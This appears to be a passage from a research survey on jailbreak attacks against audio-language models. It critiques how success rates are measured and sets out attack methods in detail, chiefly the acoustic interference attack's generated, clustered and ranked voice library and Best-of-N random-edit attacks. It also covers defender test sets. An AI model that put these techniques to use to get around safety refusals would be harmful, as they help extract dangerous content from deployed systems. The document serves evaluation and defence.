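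*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that Best-of-N attacks on text models, which made up to 10,000 tries per request, benefited disproportionately from harmless answers that an automatic judge marked as harmful. Human labellers checked 6,642 answers to five kinds of attack, all of which the judge had marked as harmful. They rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, going by the printed counts (the percentages beside them seem to be swapped). The labelled answers were not a random sample, so they do not give a general error rate for the judge.

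The paper suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. With a precision of one half, a reported 60% becomes 30%. This is a sensible first correction, although it ignores real successes that the judge missed. The precision should also be measured on the answers that the search selected, since the judge is most likely to have wrongly flagged those.

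A model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes answer a request it usually refuses, so more attempts can also produce real successes without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 unmodified requests 100 times each. With one answer per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three scoring methods. With 100, it was 100% under the phrase list, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric judge. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%, so some of the rise seems genuine.

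A fair baseline gives the plain request as many attempts as the attack. Its score then includes successes due to chance and many of the judge's false alarms, though the judge may still make more errors on an attack that produces stranger answers. Attacks should also be compared with each other using equal numbers of attempts. On Vicuna, a rewriting attack beat DeepInception by 64% to 32% when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception could collect only one. When both could collect up to five, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. The second test also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

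### Why a separate judge should score the final answer

A search that stops when its judge labels an answer harmful will sometimes stop at a harmless answer that the judge mislabelled. The risk grows if the attack uses the judge's verdicts to guide the search. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* adjusts its text to raise the judge's score, and may end up with text that produces high-scoring but harmless answers.

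A second judge helps because it sees only the answer the search has chosen. In the example above, the first judge wrongly approves an answer for 33% of the requests. If the second judge also errs 2% of the time, independently of the first, only about 0.7% of the requests still count as successes. The benefit shrinks if the two judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should be a different model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this separation where possible, but admit that their own study falls short because Qwen3-30B helped build two of the attacks it later scored.

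The second judge can also make an attack look weaker than it is. If the first judge stops the search at a false success on attempt 3 and the second judge rejects it, the attacker never makes attempt 7, which might have worked. Resuming the search after each rejection would avoid this, but it would give the second judge repeated chances to err as well.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) finds that reported success rates can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It replaces the judge's single verdict with several simpler tasks. This method is designed to avoid false alarms, even though it will miss some real jailbreaks. That works well for comparing attacks, but a company deciding whether a voice assistant is safe to release has more reason to worry about the missed jailbreaks.

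### The scoring checks in the acoustic interference study

Wang and colleagues scored attacks in two ways. The rule-based score discards answers that begin with a standard refusal phrase, then has GPT-4o rate the rest. The model-based score has GPT-4o rate the discarded answers too, in case the attacked model went on to comply after the refusal phrase. The two scores can differ considerably. On Qwen2.5-Omni (2025), the success rate for text jailbreaks accompanied by sound was 74.47% by the rule-based score and 100% by the model-based one.

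GPT-4o sometimes refused to rate an answer. After three failures, Wang and colleagues switched to the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and if that also refused, they excluded the request from the success rate. Their percentages imply that they excluded 13 of the 64 requests for Qwen2.5-Omni and 23 of 64 for GPT-4o-Audio (2024), so the 100% rate for Qwen2.5-Omni covers only 51 requests.

Two outside classifiers then scored the saved answers, including those that GPT-4o would not rate. One came from HarmBench, a test set for jailbreaks, and the other was Meta's Llama Guard 3.

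| Target model | Judge | Rated requests: text only | Rated requests: with sound | Unrated requests: text only | Unrated requests: with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | GPT-4o, model-based | 50.98% | 100.00% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | HarmBench | 72.55% | 98.04% | 15.38% | 53.85% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Llama Guard 3 | 82.35% | 96.08% | 69.23% | 100.00% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | GPT-4o, model-based | 56.10% | 75.61% | – | – |
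| GPT-4o-Audio | HarmBench | 73.17% | 78.05% | 34.78% | 47.83% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | Llama Guard 3 | 82.93% | 87.80% | 56.52% | 78.26% |

The classifiers support the high success rates with sound, but they show a much smaller gain from adding it. On the rated requests for Qwen2.5-Omni, adding sound raised the success rate by 49 points according to GPT-4o, but by 25 according to HarmBench and 14 according to Llama Guard 3. For GPT-4o-Audio, the gain fell from about 20 points to about 5, which is two requests out of 41. The scoring threshold is a likely reason. When only a 10 counts as a success, many partly harmful answers to the text alone count as failures, which leaves more room for sound to raise the rate.

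Including the unrated requests lowers the attack's overall success rate. By HarmBench's verdicts, the attack succeeded on 57 of all 64 requests for Qwen2.5-Omni (89%) and 43 of 64 for GPT-4o-Audio (67%). Wang and colleagues are right that the gain from sound was even larger on the unrated requests, but wrong to conclude that leaving them out did not make the attack look more successful. They also suspected that GPT-4o refuses to rate an answer mostly when the jailbreak has worked. The classifiers' verdicts do not support this, since the attack with sound did worse on the unrated requests in three of the four comparisons.

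Ten volunteers also rated answers from 1 to 10. For Qwen2.5-Omni with sound, the average was 5.71 by the rule-based score, 10.00 by the model-based score and 8.63 by the volunteers. The volunteers' average was closer to the model-based score, which supports Wang and colleagues' preference for it. For GPT-4o-Audio, the volunteers' average was almost the same with sound (6.86) as with text alone (6.78), whereas for Qwen2.5-Omni it rose from 5.43 to 8.63.

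Some of the rule-based figures are hard to reconcile. If 74.47% of the requests scored 10, their average could not be below 7.7, so the average of 5.71 must cover a different set of answers. On a set of milder requests, Qwen2.5-Omni with sound had a rule-based rate of 41.67% but a model-based rate of 11.27%, although rating the discarded answers should only add successes.

In smaller checks on audio attacks, people and automatic judges agreed fairly well. In *GRM* (2026), a judge model counted 18 successes among 20 answers from Qwen2-Audio, and three people counted 17.3 on average. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025), three volunteers found slightly more successes than Llama Guard 3, by less than 4.5 points. That comparison used one answer per question, so it provides little evidence about errors that build up over many attempts.

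### JALMBench

Peng and colleagues, who used JALMBench to compare written and spoken requests, also used it to compare eight attacks under one scoring rule. The benchmark has 246 requests, drawn from four existing test sets, and 245,355 recordings totaling more than 1,000 hours. The twelve models tested date from 2023 to 2025. Four of the attacks are text jailbreaks read aloud, and the paper classes the other four as originating in audio. The table lists the attacks by average success rate on spoken input.

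| Attack | Attempts allowed per request | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 21.5% |
| DeepInception, nested stories | 1 | 21.8% |
| DAN, a stock jailbreak template | 1 | 22.8% |
| ICA, examples of harmful answers placed before the request | 3 | 42.3% |
| AMSE, single edits to the recording | 18 | 45.4% |
| SSJ, one word spelled aloud | 1 | 54.2% |
| Best-of-N, random combinations of edits | 600 | 88.9% |
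| PAP, persuasive rewording | 40 | 90.4% |
| AdvWave, rewording guided by a judge | Up to 30 rounds | 96.2% |

(One table in the paper seems to swap the labels of best-of-N and SSJ, and of DAN and ICA. The figures here follow its detailed results and discussion.)

The three attacks near or above 90% also had the most attempts. The comparison does not separate the quality of an attack from the number of attempts it had, though SSJ did well with only one.

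Peng and colleagues conclude that attacks originating in audio are generally stronger, and that models are highly vulnerable to manipulation of the sound itself. AdvWave only weakly supports this, because the version in the table rewrites the words and then has a synthesiser read them. Another version, which computes perturbations from a model's weights, averaged a success rate of 81.2% on three models. The voice made little difference on average. Success rates for plain requests stayed between 21.5% and 24.5% across six human speakers and synthetic voices that varied in gender, accent and synthesiser. Individual models varied more; for example, a British accent cut the rate on SALMONN from 38.6% to 19.1%.

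GPT-4o was the judge throughout. When it rated 1,080 answers three times each, its ratings differed for 0.83% of them, and two other judge models largely agreed with it. *LatentBreak* (2025) likewise calls the HarmBench classifier reliable partly because its results hardly changed between runs. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate, since it can make the same mistake every time.

Human review is a better test. Reviewers disagreed with GPT-4o on only three of 180 answers, all harmless ones that it had marked as harmful. Peng and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 1.7%, but the 180 include answers that GPT-4o had marked as failures. If half the sample came from each group, as the design intended, GPT-4o was wrong in 3 of 90 harmful verdicts, or 3.3%. The sample also included at most twelve successes for each attack, one per model. This is a weak check on best-of-N, which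 makes 600 attempts, and on AdvWave, which used GPT-4o with the same scoring prompt both to guide the search and to measure the result.

### Measures of stealth

A harmfulness score doesn't measure whether anyone would notice the attack, which matters most in audio prompt injection. Feng and colleagues argue that detectability, computation and the number of queries should be reported alongside the success rate.

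Intelligibility is the easiest property to measure. Word error rate compares a recogniser's transcript with the intended words and counts the mistakes. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), which tests speech hidden at frequencies near the upper limit of hearing, reports error rates of 2.3% to 2.9% in four settings, from an office to a street. These low rates mean that the recogniser could make out the hidden words, but they do not show whether a person nearby heard anything.

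Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) compares the rise and fall of the sound in the altered recording with that in a clean copy, so it needs no transcript. A related measure, PESQ, estimates how listeners would rate the quality of the speech, which makes it the closest of these automatic scores to a test of naturalness. *GRM* reports both, and its perturbations scored better than best-of-N edits on every model tested. Both measures need a clean original, which a victim would seldom have.

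To test whether the harmful intent would show up in a transcript, Chen and colleagues transcribed their AUDIOJAILBREAK recordings with Whisper and used OpenAI's moderation tool to rate the text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Recordings from three earlier attacks scored between 0.61 and 0.78, while their own scored close to 0 once they had disguised the request. This is good evidence that the audio would pass a transcript-based filter. A recording with a harmless transcript can still sound very strange, so Chen and colleagues also ran tests with listeners.

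Listener tests measure different things. For *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), three students rated the clarity of 150 increasingly noisy recordings from 0 to 10, to find out how much distortion makes speech impossible to understand. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) hid attacks in a recording of a harmless sentence, then quoted the sentence to six people and asked whether the audio sounded like it. Telling listeners what to expect makes the words easier to hear, and someone could answer yes despite noticing an odd buzz. In a stricter test, listeners would hear a mix of altered and untouched recordings, with no hint of the content, and say whether anything sounded wrong. Comparing how often they found each kind suspicious would show how much of their suspicion the attack had caused.

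## How libraries of sounds are generated, filtered and ranked

With a sound library, an attacker makes, sorts and tests a set of sounds once, then tries them on any number of requests. If the library takes $C$ queries to build, and a request takes $q_{\text{lib}}$ queries with it and $q_{\text{new}}$ without it, the library pays for itself once the number of requests $R$ satisfies

$$R > \frac{C}{q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{lib}}}$$

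Testing a library of 1,000 voices, each speaking three sentences, against 64 requests would take 192,000 answers. The acoustic interference attack of Wang and colleagues needed 11.7 queries per request on average across ten models, while best-of-N used 600 in the benchmark by Peng and colleagues. At those rates, the queries saved by using the library instead of best-of-N would offset the initial 192,000 after about 330 requests. The attacker can also collect those initial answers from a private copy of an open model, where no provider will notice.

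Testers store sounds so that they can play the same set to each new version of a model. A change in the results is then more likely to come from the model than from the sounds.

### Recorded, edited and sampled sounds

A library can start from real recordings. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) mixed spoken requests with background noise, music and speech from a public collection, and used one fixed recording of each kind to make the effect of the other settings easier to analyse. Real recordings contain irregularities that a synthesiser may never produce, but they are slow to collect. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) had three people read the same 20 requests, which produced only 60 recordings per speaking style.

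Applying a fixed list of edits to existing recordings is much faster. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* applied 20 edits to each of 4,700 spoken requests to produce 94,000 new recordings. The tester knows exactly what changed in each one, but can only find weaknesses that the list covers. Each recording contains the words of its request, so an attacker with a new request can reuse the edits but not the recordings.

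The third source is a generative model that selects the voice. Sampling from it can produce combinations of pitch, pace, accent and noise that nobody would have listed. The attacker then needs a way to sort a large number of unlabelled sounds. Wang and colleagues took this approach. In their attack, the harmful request is given as text and the sound contains only harmless words, so the finished clips can accompany any request.

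### From 5,000 voices to a labelled library

Wang and colleagues used a speech generator to produce 5,000 clips of the same harmless sentence without specifying a voice, so each clip had a randomly chosen one. They saved each clip with the generator's internal description of the voice, which let them reuse that voice for other sentences. Because the sentence never changed, the clips differed mainly in how they sounded.

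A larger sample is more likely to include rare voices. If a type of voice makes up a share $f$ of the generator's output, the chance of getting it at least once in 5,000 samples is $1-(1-f)^{5000}$. That is over 99% for a one-in-a-thousand voice and 63% for one in 5,000. Wang and colleagues argue that sampling avoids the bias of ready-made style labels. But it introduces the generator's own bias, since voices that were common in its training data will probably dominate the samples, and voices it cannot produce will never appear.

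They then removed clips of abnormal length, an easy way to catch speech generators that stopped early or ran on. The filter probably also removes some very slow and very fast speakers, which is unfortunate because speed later turned out to be one of the properties that best separated successful sounds from unsuccessful ones. It also misses garbled clips of normal length. Qian and Li filtered their 100 requests more strictly, dropping three because a transcript of the audio differed from the intended words by 5% or more, one for poor audio quality and one as a duplicate.

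To compare the remaining clips, Wang and colleagues turned each into an embedding, a vector arranged so that similar sounds lie close together. They used two networks. WavLM, which learns from unlabelled speech, was meant to capture delivery, emotion and recording conditions, and CLAP, which learns to match sounds with written descriptions, was meant to capture the words. If $w$ and $c$ are the two embeddings, each scaled to length 1, and $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end, then

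$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(c \oplus w), \qquad z\cdot z' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(c\cdot c' + w\cdot w')$$

The similarity of two clips is therefore the average of their similarities under the two networks.

Decent evidence suggests that WavLM suits this job. In *Bayesian Speech Synthesizers Can Learn from Multiple Teachers* (2025), distances in one of its middle layers rose with differences in duration, pitch and energy between readings of the same sentence. It is less certain that the embedding can tell speakers apart. *Investigating self-supervised features for expressive, multilingual voice conversion* (2025) took the words from the upper layers of a small WavLM because the first layers probably hold most of the information about the speaker. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (2024) found speaker information in the early layers of the large version and again near the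 end. Wang and colleagues used layers 6 to 12, so their embedding may treat two different people with a similar delivery as near-duplicates.

CLAP embeddings capture much about how speech sounds as well as its words. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) could predict reverberation and loudness in studio speech from the embeddings with a linear formula ($R^2$ of 0.92 for each, where 1 is perfect). For spectral centroid, a measure of how bright a sound is, the formula did much worse than always guessing the average, but it reached 0.75 when the same property was measured in semitones. This suggests that the formula was badly fitted, so the failure is weak evidence that distances between embeddings miss brightness. Subtler qualities, such as speaking style, may be a bigger problem. Diwan, Choi and Harwath (2026),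 in *ParaSpeechCLAP*, built a new model because existing ones handled only a narrow set of style descriptions.

Wang and colleagues next removed near-duplicates. They used k-means, which sorts points into groups around a set of centres, and then applied it again within each group. From each final cluster they kept the clip at the centre and several clips far from it. The central clip represents the common voice, and the others preserve unusual voices that would otherwise be lost in a large group. Failed syntheses also tend to lie far from the centre, so this step can undo some of the filtering.

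Clustering does not guarantee a balanced selection. Chen et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, used hierarchical clustering to pick a tenth of a very uneven collection of images. The selection kept the overall diversity but was still somewhat unbalanced. *MarineSet* (2026), a collection of underwater recordings, addresses the imbalance more directly by keeping every recording from small clusters and capping the number taken from large ones.

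Finally, Wang and colleagues rated each voice from 0 to 9 on 12 scales. Four describe the speaker (gender, age, pitch and how standard the pronunciation is), four describe the delivery (positive or negative emotion, steadiness, energy and speed), and four describe the signal (noise level, noise complexity, brightness and synthetic glitches). Each score was a weighted average of a rating from GPT-4o and one from signal-processing rules.

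The averages then went into ten bins with equal numbers of sounds, which makes the scores easy to misread. A 0 for age is supposed to mean a child, but it actually means the youngest-sounding tenth of the library. If the generator produced only adult voices, some of them would still score 0.

GPT-4o's ratings are also unreliable. In *ParaPairAudioBench*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two recordings better fitted a description, or whether they tied. GPT-4o Audio was right 34.9% of the time on age and 39.3% on gender, where guessing gives 33.3%. It scored low largely because it declared too few ties. When there was a real difference, it was right 61.0% of the time on age and 65.3% on gender. It did better on speaking rate, at 77.6%, where guessing gives 50%. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of how well speech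 followed style instructions correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.355), while Gemini's correlated more strongly (0.640). Signal processing can correct pitch, but no equally simple formula exists for age.

These errors would not weaken the attack, because the ranking does not use the labels, but they affect the explanation of it. Wang and colleagues compared the most and least successful quarters of the library and found the largest differences in pitch, emotion, speed and gender. They conclude that the speaker and the delivery matter more than signal qualities such as brightness. Pitch, gender and age tend to vary together in real voices, so a single difference could show up on all three scales. Wang and colleagues also wrongly treat the size of each difference as a test of significance. Repeatedly shuffling the clips between the two groups would show how large a difference arises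 by chance.

### Ranking by past success

For the ranking, Wang and colleagues had each selected voice speak three short harmless sentences. They paired the clips with 64 text jailbreaks written for requests in JailbreakBench and tested the pairs on Qwen2.5-Omni (2025). They had already sent each text five times without sound and grouped the texts by GPT-4o's average rating out of 10. Twelve were strong (above 8), 33 were weak (below 2), and 19 were in between.

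Each clip $x$ got the score

$$S(x) = \sum_{b} \lambda_b\,\big(\text{ASR}_b(x) + G_b(x)\big)$$

where $b$ runs over the three groups, $\text{ASR}_b$ is the success rate in a group, and $G_b$ is GPT-4o's average rating, rescaled. The weight $\lambda_b$ is largest for the weak texts, because those are the ones that need help. A voice took its place in the ranking from the best of its three clips.

The sounds made weak and middling texts succeed more often, but strong texts less often, so Wang and colleagues describe the effect as interference with the model's processing, which can help or hurt an attack. The attack therefore sends the text alone first and adds sounds only if that fails.

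Some of this two-way effect would appear without any sound, because of regression to the mean. Some of the texts that averaged above 8 over five tries scored that high partly by chance, so the group's average would tend to fall on new tries. The average of texts chosen for low ratings would likewise tend to rise. Sending every text alone five more times would show how much of the change is due to this regression.

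Luck also affects the ranking of the sounds. If 1,000 clips each had a true success rate of 30% on the 33 weak texts and were tried once per text, their observed rates would vary with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The top 30 clips would average about 48%, but they would fall back to 30% on new texts.

### The attack's results

In the attack, Wang and colleagues first sent the text alone several times. If that failed, they sent it again with up to 30 sounds from the top of the ranking. They tested ten models on the JailbreakBench texts and on 100 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection. The table uses their model-based score.

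| Model | JailbreakBench: text only | JailbreakBench: with sound | WildJailbreak: text only | WildJailbreak: with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | 50.98% | 100.00% | 47.89% | 95.77% |
| Kimi-Audio (2025) | 14.54% | 72.73% | 17.86% | 47.62% |
| LLaMA-Omni (2024) | 9.68% | 32.26% | 23.40% | 43.62% |
| GPT-4o-Audio (2024) | 56.10% | 75.61% | 29.85% | 52.24% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro (2025) | 50.00% | 100.00% | 35.00% | 98.33% |
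| Gemini-3-Pro (2025) | 34.48% | 93.10% | 37.14% | 85.71% |
| Average of all ten | 44.3% | 83.3% | 39.6% | 76.7% |

The rate rose on every model, but the size of the increase depends partly on the scoring method. Under the rule-based score, which excludes answers that open with a refusal, the rate rose from 44% to 72% for Gemini-2.5-Pro on JailbreakBench and from 15.79% to 44.74% for Gemini-3-Pro.

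Wang and colleagues say that their attack beats most attacks that run a new search for each request. But in their comparison, at least one of these request-specific attacks had a higher success rate on four of the seven models where they list both kinds. On GPT-4o-Audio, for example, AdvWave reached 91.10%. Some of the figures for the request-specific attacks come from Peng and colleagues, who used a looser scoring rule, so the comparison does not establish which approach is stronger.

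### How much the ranking adds

Wang and colleagues repeated the JailbreakBench test with the 30 lowest-ranked sounds, and again with ordinary synthetic speech that used no voice from the library. The counts in brackets are the most likely ones given the percentages. The totals are below 64 because some answers received no rating.

| Sounds | Qwen2.5-Omni | GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 | 100.00% (51 of 51) | 75.61% (31 of 41) |
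| Bottom 30 | 97.96% (48 of 49) | 67.50% (27 of 40) |
| Ordinary synthetic speech | 85.19% (46 of 54) | 71.11% (32 of 45) |

On Qwen2.5-Omni, the model that produced the ranking, the results for the top 30 and bottom 30 sounds in the library differ by a single failure. Under the rule-based score, the bottom 30 did slightly better, at 75.61% against 74.47%. On GPT-4o-Audio, the top 30 beat the bottom 30 by 8 points, but ordinary speech also beat the bottom 30, and all three results are within a few requests of each other. Wang and colleagues conclude that building and ranking the library are both necessary, but the evidence for ranking is weak, and the evidence for the library is mostly the 15-point gap between the top 30 and ordinary speech on one model.

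Final success rates are also a poor test of a ranking, because an attacker who can try 30 sounds may still succeed with a bad order, only later. The ranking was meant to save queries, so a better test would compare how many sounds the attack needs when it tries them from highest ranked to lowest, from lowest to highest, and in random order. A ranking that halved the number of queries would be valuable to an attacker even if every order ended at 98% success.

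Ordinary speech accounts for most of the gain over text alone. It raised the rate on Qwen2.5-Omni by about 34 points, compared with 49 for the top 30, and on GPT-4o-Audio by 15 points, compared with about 20. Some of that may come from having any audio input, since Yang and colleagues found that even silence could weaken refusal in some models. The spoken words may also contribute, because a harmless sentence can still encourage a model to help.

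Much of the increase with sound may come from trying more often. The text-only figures count only the tries made before any sound was added, while the figures with sound count those tries and up to 30 more, so they could not be lower. Repetition alone overcame Llama 2's refusals in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with published attacks in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat (2023) 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published text jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same requests with about the same number of tries, though under a slightly different judge.

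The acoustic interference study has no such control, but its own figures suggest that one is necessary. It gives a text-only success rate of about 8% for the weak texts. That rate cannot come from the five tries used to group them, because a single 10 among five ratings would bring the average to at least 2.8, above the limit for the weak group. If it comes from other tries, weak texts sometimes succeed without help. If each had an 8% chance per try, then 30 more tries without sound would succeed on

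$$1 - (1-0.08)^{30} \approx 0.92$$

or 92% of them. The true figure would be lower if a few texts accounted for most of the successes, and it could be far lower. Sending each failed text 30 more times, once without sound and once with silence, would show what the voices add.

### Ranking and testing on the same texts

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack depends on the model, requests and judge used to build it, any of which may change in the final test. Wang and colleagues ranked the sounds by their success with 64 JailbreakBench requests on Qwen2.5-Omni, as judged by GPT-4o, and then reported their success with the same requests, model and judge. The 100% success rate therefore partly measures how well the library fits its own training data. For GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the target model was new but the requests and judge were the same.

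The WildJailbreak texts were not used in the ranking, so the results on them partly address this objection. Across the ten models, the average gain was 37.1 points on WildJailbreak and 38.9 on JailbreakBench. If the library had worked only on the texts used to rank it, the gain should have been much smaller on WildJailbreak. This is consistent with the small difference between the top and bottom 30, since a ranking that adds little cannot inflate the result much. However, the WildJailbreak test still gave the attack with sound more tries than the text alone.

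A third set of texts was harder. Wang and colleagues took 100 prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and used one message from each conversation without its context. Adding sound raised the success rate from 4.23% to 11.27% on Qwen2.5-Omni, from 2.94% to 23.53% on Gemini 2.5, and from zero to 1.10% (one success in 91) on GPT-4o-Audio. The paper describes these gains as typically several-fold, which is true of most of them, but the final rates are still low. Except on Gemini, the sounds seem to help little unless the text is already a fairly good jailbreak.

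Qian and Li ran a cleaner experiment, with far fewer sounds and no ranking. A synthesiser spoke the same words for each request in six fixed ways, one of them neutral. On Qwen2-Audio (2024), neutral speech succeeded on 4 of 95 requests, while each of the other five deliveries succeeded on between 28 and 38. Each delivery had only one try per request, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference.

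Using all six deliveries raised the total only to 44 of 95 (46.3%). If their successes had been independent, the total would have been about 84. Most of the deliveries evidently worked on the same requests even though they sounded quite different, so clustering a library by sound won't reveal this kind of overlap. The six deliveries still did slightly better than Qian and Li's version of best-of-N, which reached 41.0% with about 7,000 edited versions. A few well-chosen sounds may therefore work as well as thousands of random ones, though this was one comparison on one model.

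### The same steps in a defender's test set

A developer can use much of the same pipeline to test whether a model stays safe across voices. Unlike an attacker, who needs only one sound that works, the developer needs to estimate how often sounds work. The developer should therefore keep sounds that currently fail, since they may succeed on the next model.

Feng and colleagues distinguish benchmarks that contain only text jailbreaks read aloud from those that vary the sound itself. A test set needs both kinds of attack for good coverage. VoxSafeBench, by Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the acoustic interference study), adds cases in which the speaker or the surroundings change what a safe answer would be.

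Testing only the ends of a scale, such as calm speech and shouting, could miss the riskiest sounds in between. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded harmful requests in several emotions and intensities, and found that medium intensity was often the riskiest.

Comparisons between voices are fairer when every voice reads the same requests. *Safety for Whom?* gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B the same 290 items in voices of different apparent age and sex, so harder questions could not explain a difference between voices. A set like this should also include harmless requests in the same voices, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everyone who sounds upset. Qian and Li used 500 harmless emotional recordings to check for such refusals.

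Removing duplicates prevents a common voice from dominating the average and keeps the tester from overestimating the amount of evidence. If a test has $n$ recordings in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the recordings are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Qian and Li warn that their 60 human recordings are not 60 independent trials, because they share speakers and requests. Grouping them by request gives $m = 3$, and if $\rho$ were 0.5, the 60 would be worth 30.

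A developer who uses the library to train a model to refuse harmful requests should keep some of the sounds for testing. If the training set contains near-duplicates of those sounds, the model will look safer than it is. Assigning whole clusters to either training or testing avoids most of this problem. A stricter test would also use new requests and voices from a different generator, because a model can learn to recognise the quirks of one synthesiser without becoming any safer with real people.

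## Random sampling and the number of attempts

The simplest way to choose the next candidate is at random. A Best-of-N attack randomly alters a harmful request, submits it, and has a judge model check the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker tries a new random variant, and continues until one succeeds or all $N$ attempts are used. The result of one attempt does not influence the next, and the attacker needs only the target model's answers.

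Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced the method in December 2024 in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They found it while testing audio-language models. Single edits, such as changing the speed or adding noise, raised the success rate of plain harmful requests by at most about 5 percentage points. Combining several edits at random and trying repeatedly worked much better. They then extended the method to text and images.

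### The original audio experiment

Human speakers recorded 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. For each attempt, Hughes and colleagues drew random values for the speed, pitch and volume of the recording and for the loudness of background speech, noise and music. They allowed up to 7,200 attempts per request.

| Model (2024) | Requests broken within 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% |
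| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 71% |
| DiVA, an open model built on Llama 3 8B | 87% |

(A footnote in the paper says that API limits restricted the audio results for GPT-4o to 74 of the requests.)

GPT-4o judged the answers during the search, and Hughes and colleagues then read every answer it flagged. This removes most of the false alarms that build up over thousands of attempts. Their definition of success was fairly loose, since they counted any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

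The success rates for smaller budgets are estimates, averaged over 100 random reshuffles of each request's recorded outcomes. Reshuffling probably inflates these rates. If a search stopped at its first success on attempt 1,000, reshuffling moves that success to about attempt 500 on average. The rates at 7,200 attempts are unaffected.

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law:

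$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded, so under the formula every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by the same factor. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the audio success rates at 7,200 attempts with an average error of 2.5 percentage points. Across text, images and audio, the forecasts tended to be too low for the models that ended with high success rates.

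### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at one request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt. The chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%, although no single attempt is more effective. In Best-of-N, $p$ is the average chance of success over all the variants the attacker might draw.

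Some requests in a benchmark are much harder to break than others. Suppose half of them have $p = 0.10$ and the other half $p = 0.001$. The last column of the table shows the results if every request had the average chance of 5.05%.

| Attempts | Easy half | Hard half | All requests | If all were equally difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 2.0% | 44.9% | 64.5% |
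| 100 | >99.9% | 9.5% | 54.8% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | >99.9% | 63.2% | 81.6% | >99.9% |

The attack soon succeeds on the easy requests, so further progress depends on requests with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt. Reaching a 90% success rate overall takes about 1,600 attempts, whereas 45 would be enough if all the requests were equally difficult.

The audio data show the same effect. Hughes and colleagues submitted all 159 requests with the same 480 random combinations of edits, and the dataset they built from the results implies about 902 successes in 76,320 attempts, or 1.2%. If every request had a 1.2% chance of success on each attempt, 480 attempts would break 99.7% of the requests. On the two Gemini models, 7,200 attempts broke only 59% and 71% of them.

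The spread of difficulty across prompts can also change when the average does not. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of a text model's answers while testing 100 harmful prompts. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but individual prompts' chances of success became much more varied. With little randomness, most prompts nearly always work or nearly always fail, so retrying adds little. With more randomness, a prompt that usually fails has some chance of working each time, so repeated attempts can succeed. A test that makes one attempt per request could therefore miss a setting that makes a model much easier to break by retrying.

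### How far the curve can be extended

A power law can arise from a mixture of easy and hard requests, even though the formula for each one is exponential. One common model draws each request's $p$ from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Averaging over the requests gives

$$\text{ASR}(N) = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

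where $B$ is the beta function. The fraction is the share of requests still unbroken, and for large $N$ it shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a tiny chance of success, which makes the curve slow.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested this model on text jailbreaks and found that it did not fit. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, others succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts. The study had to add a group of requests modeled as never succeeding ($p = 0$), which caps the success rate however many attempts the attacker makes.

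It is hard to tell whether such a ceiling exists. If a request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding on each attempt, 100 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, so it looks much like a request that can never succeed. Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may eventually succeed on any request, but acknowledge that this needs testing with many more attempts.

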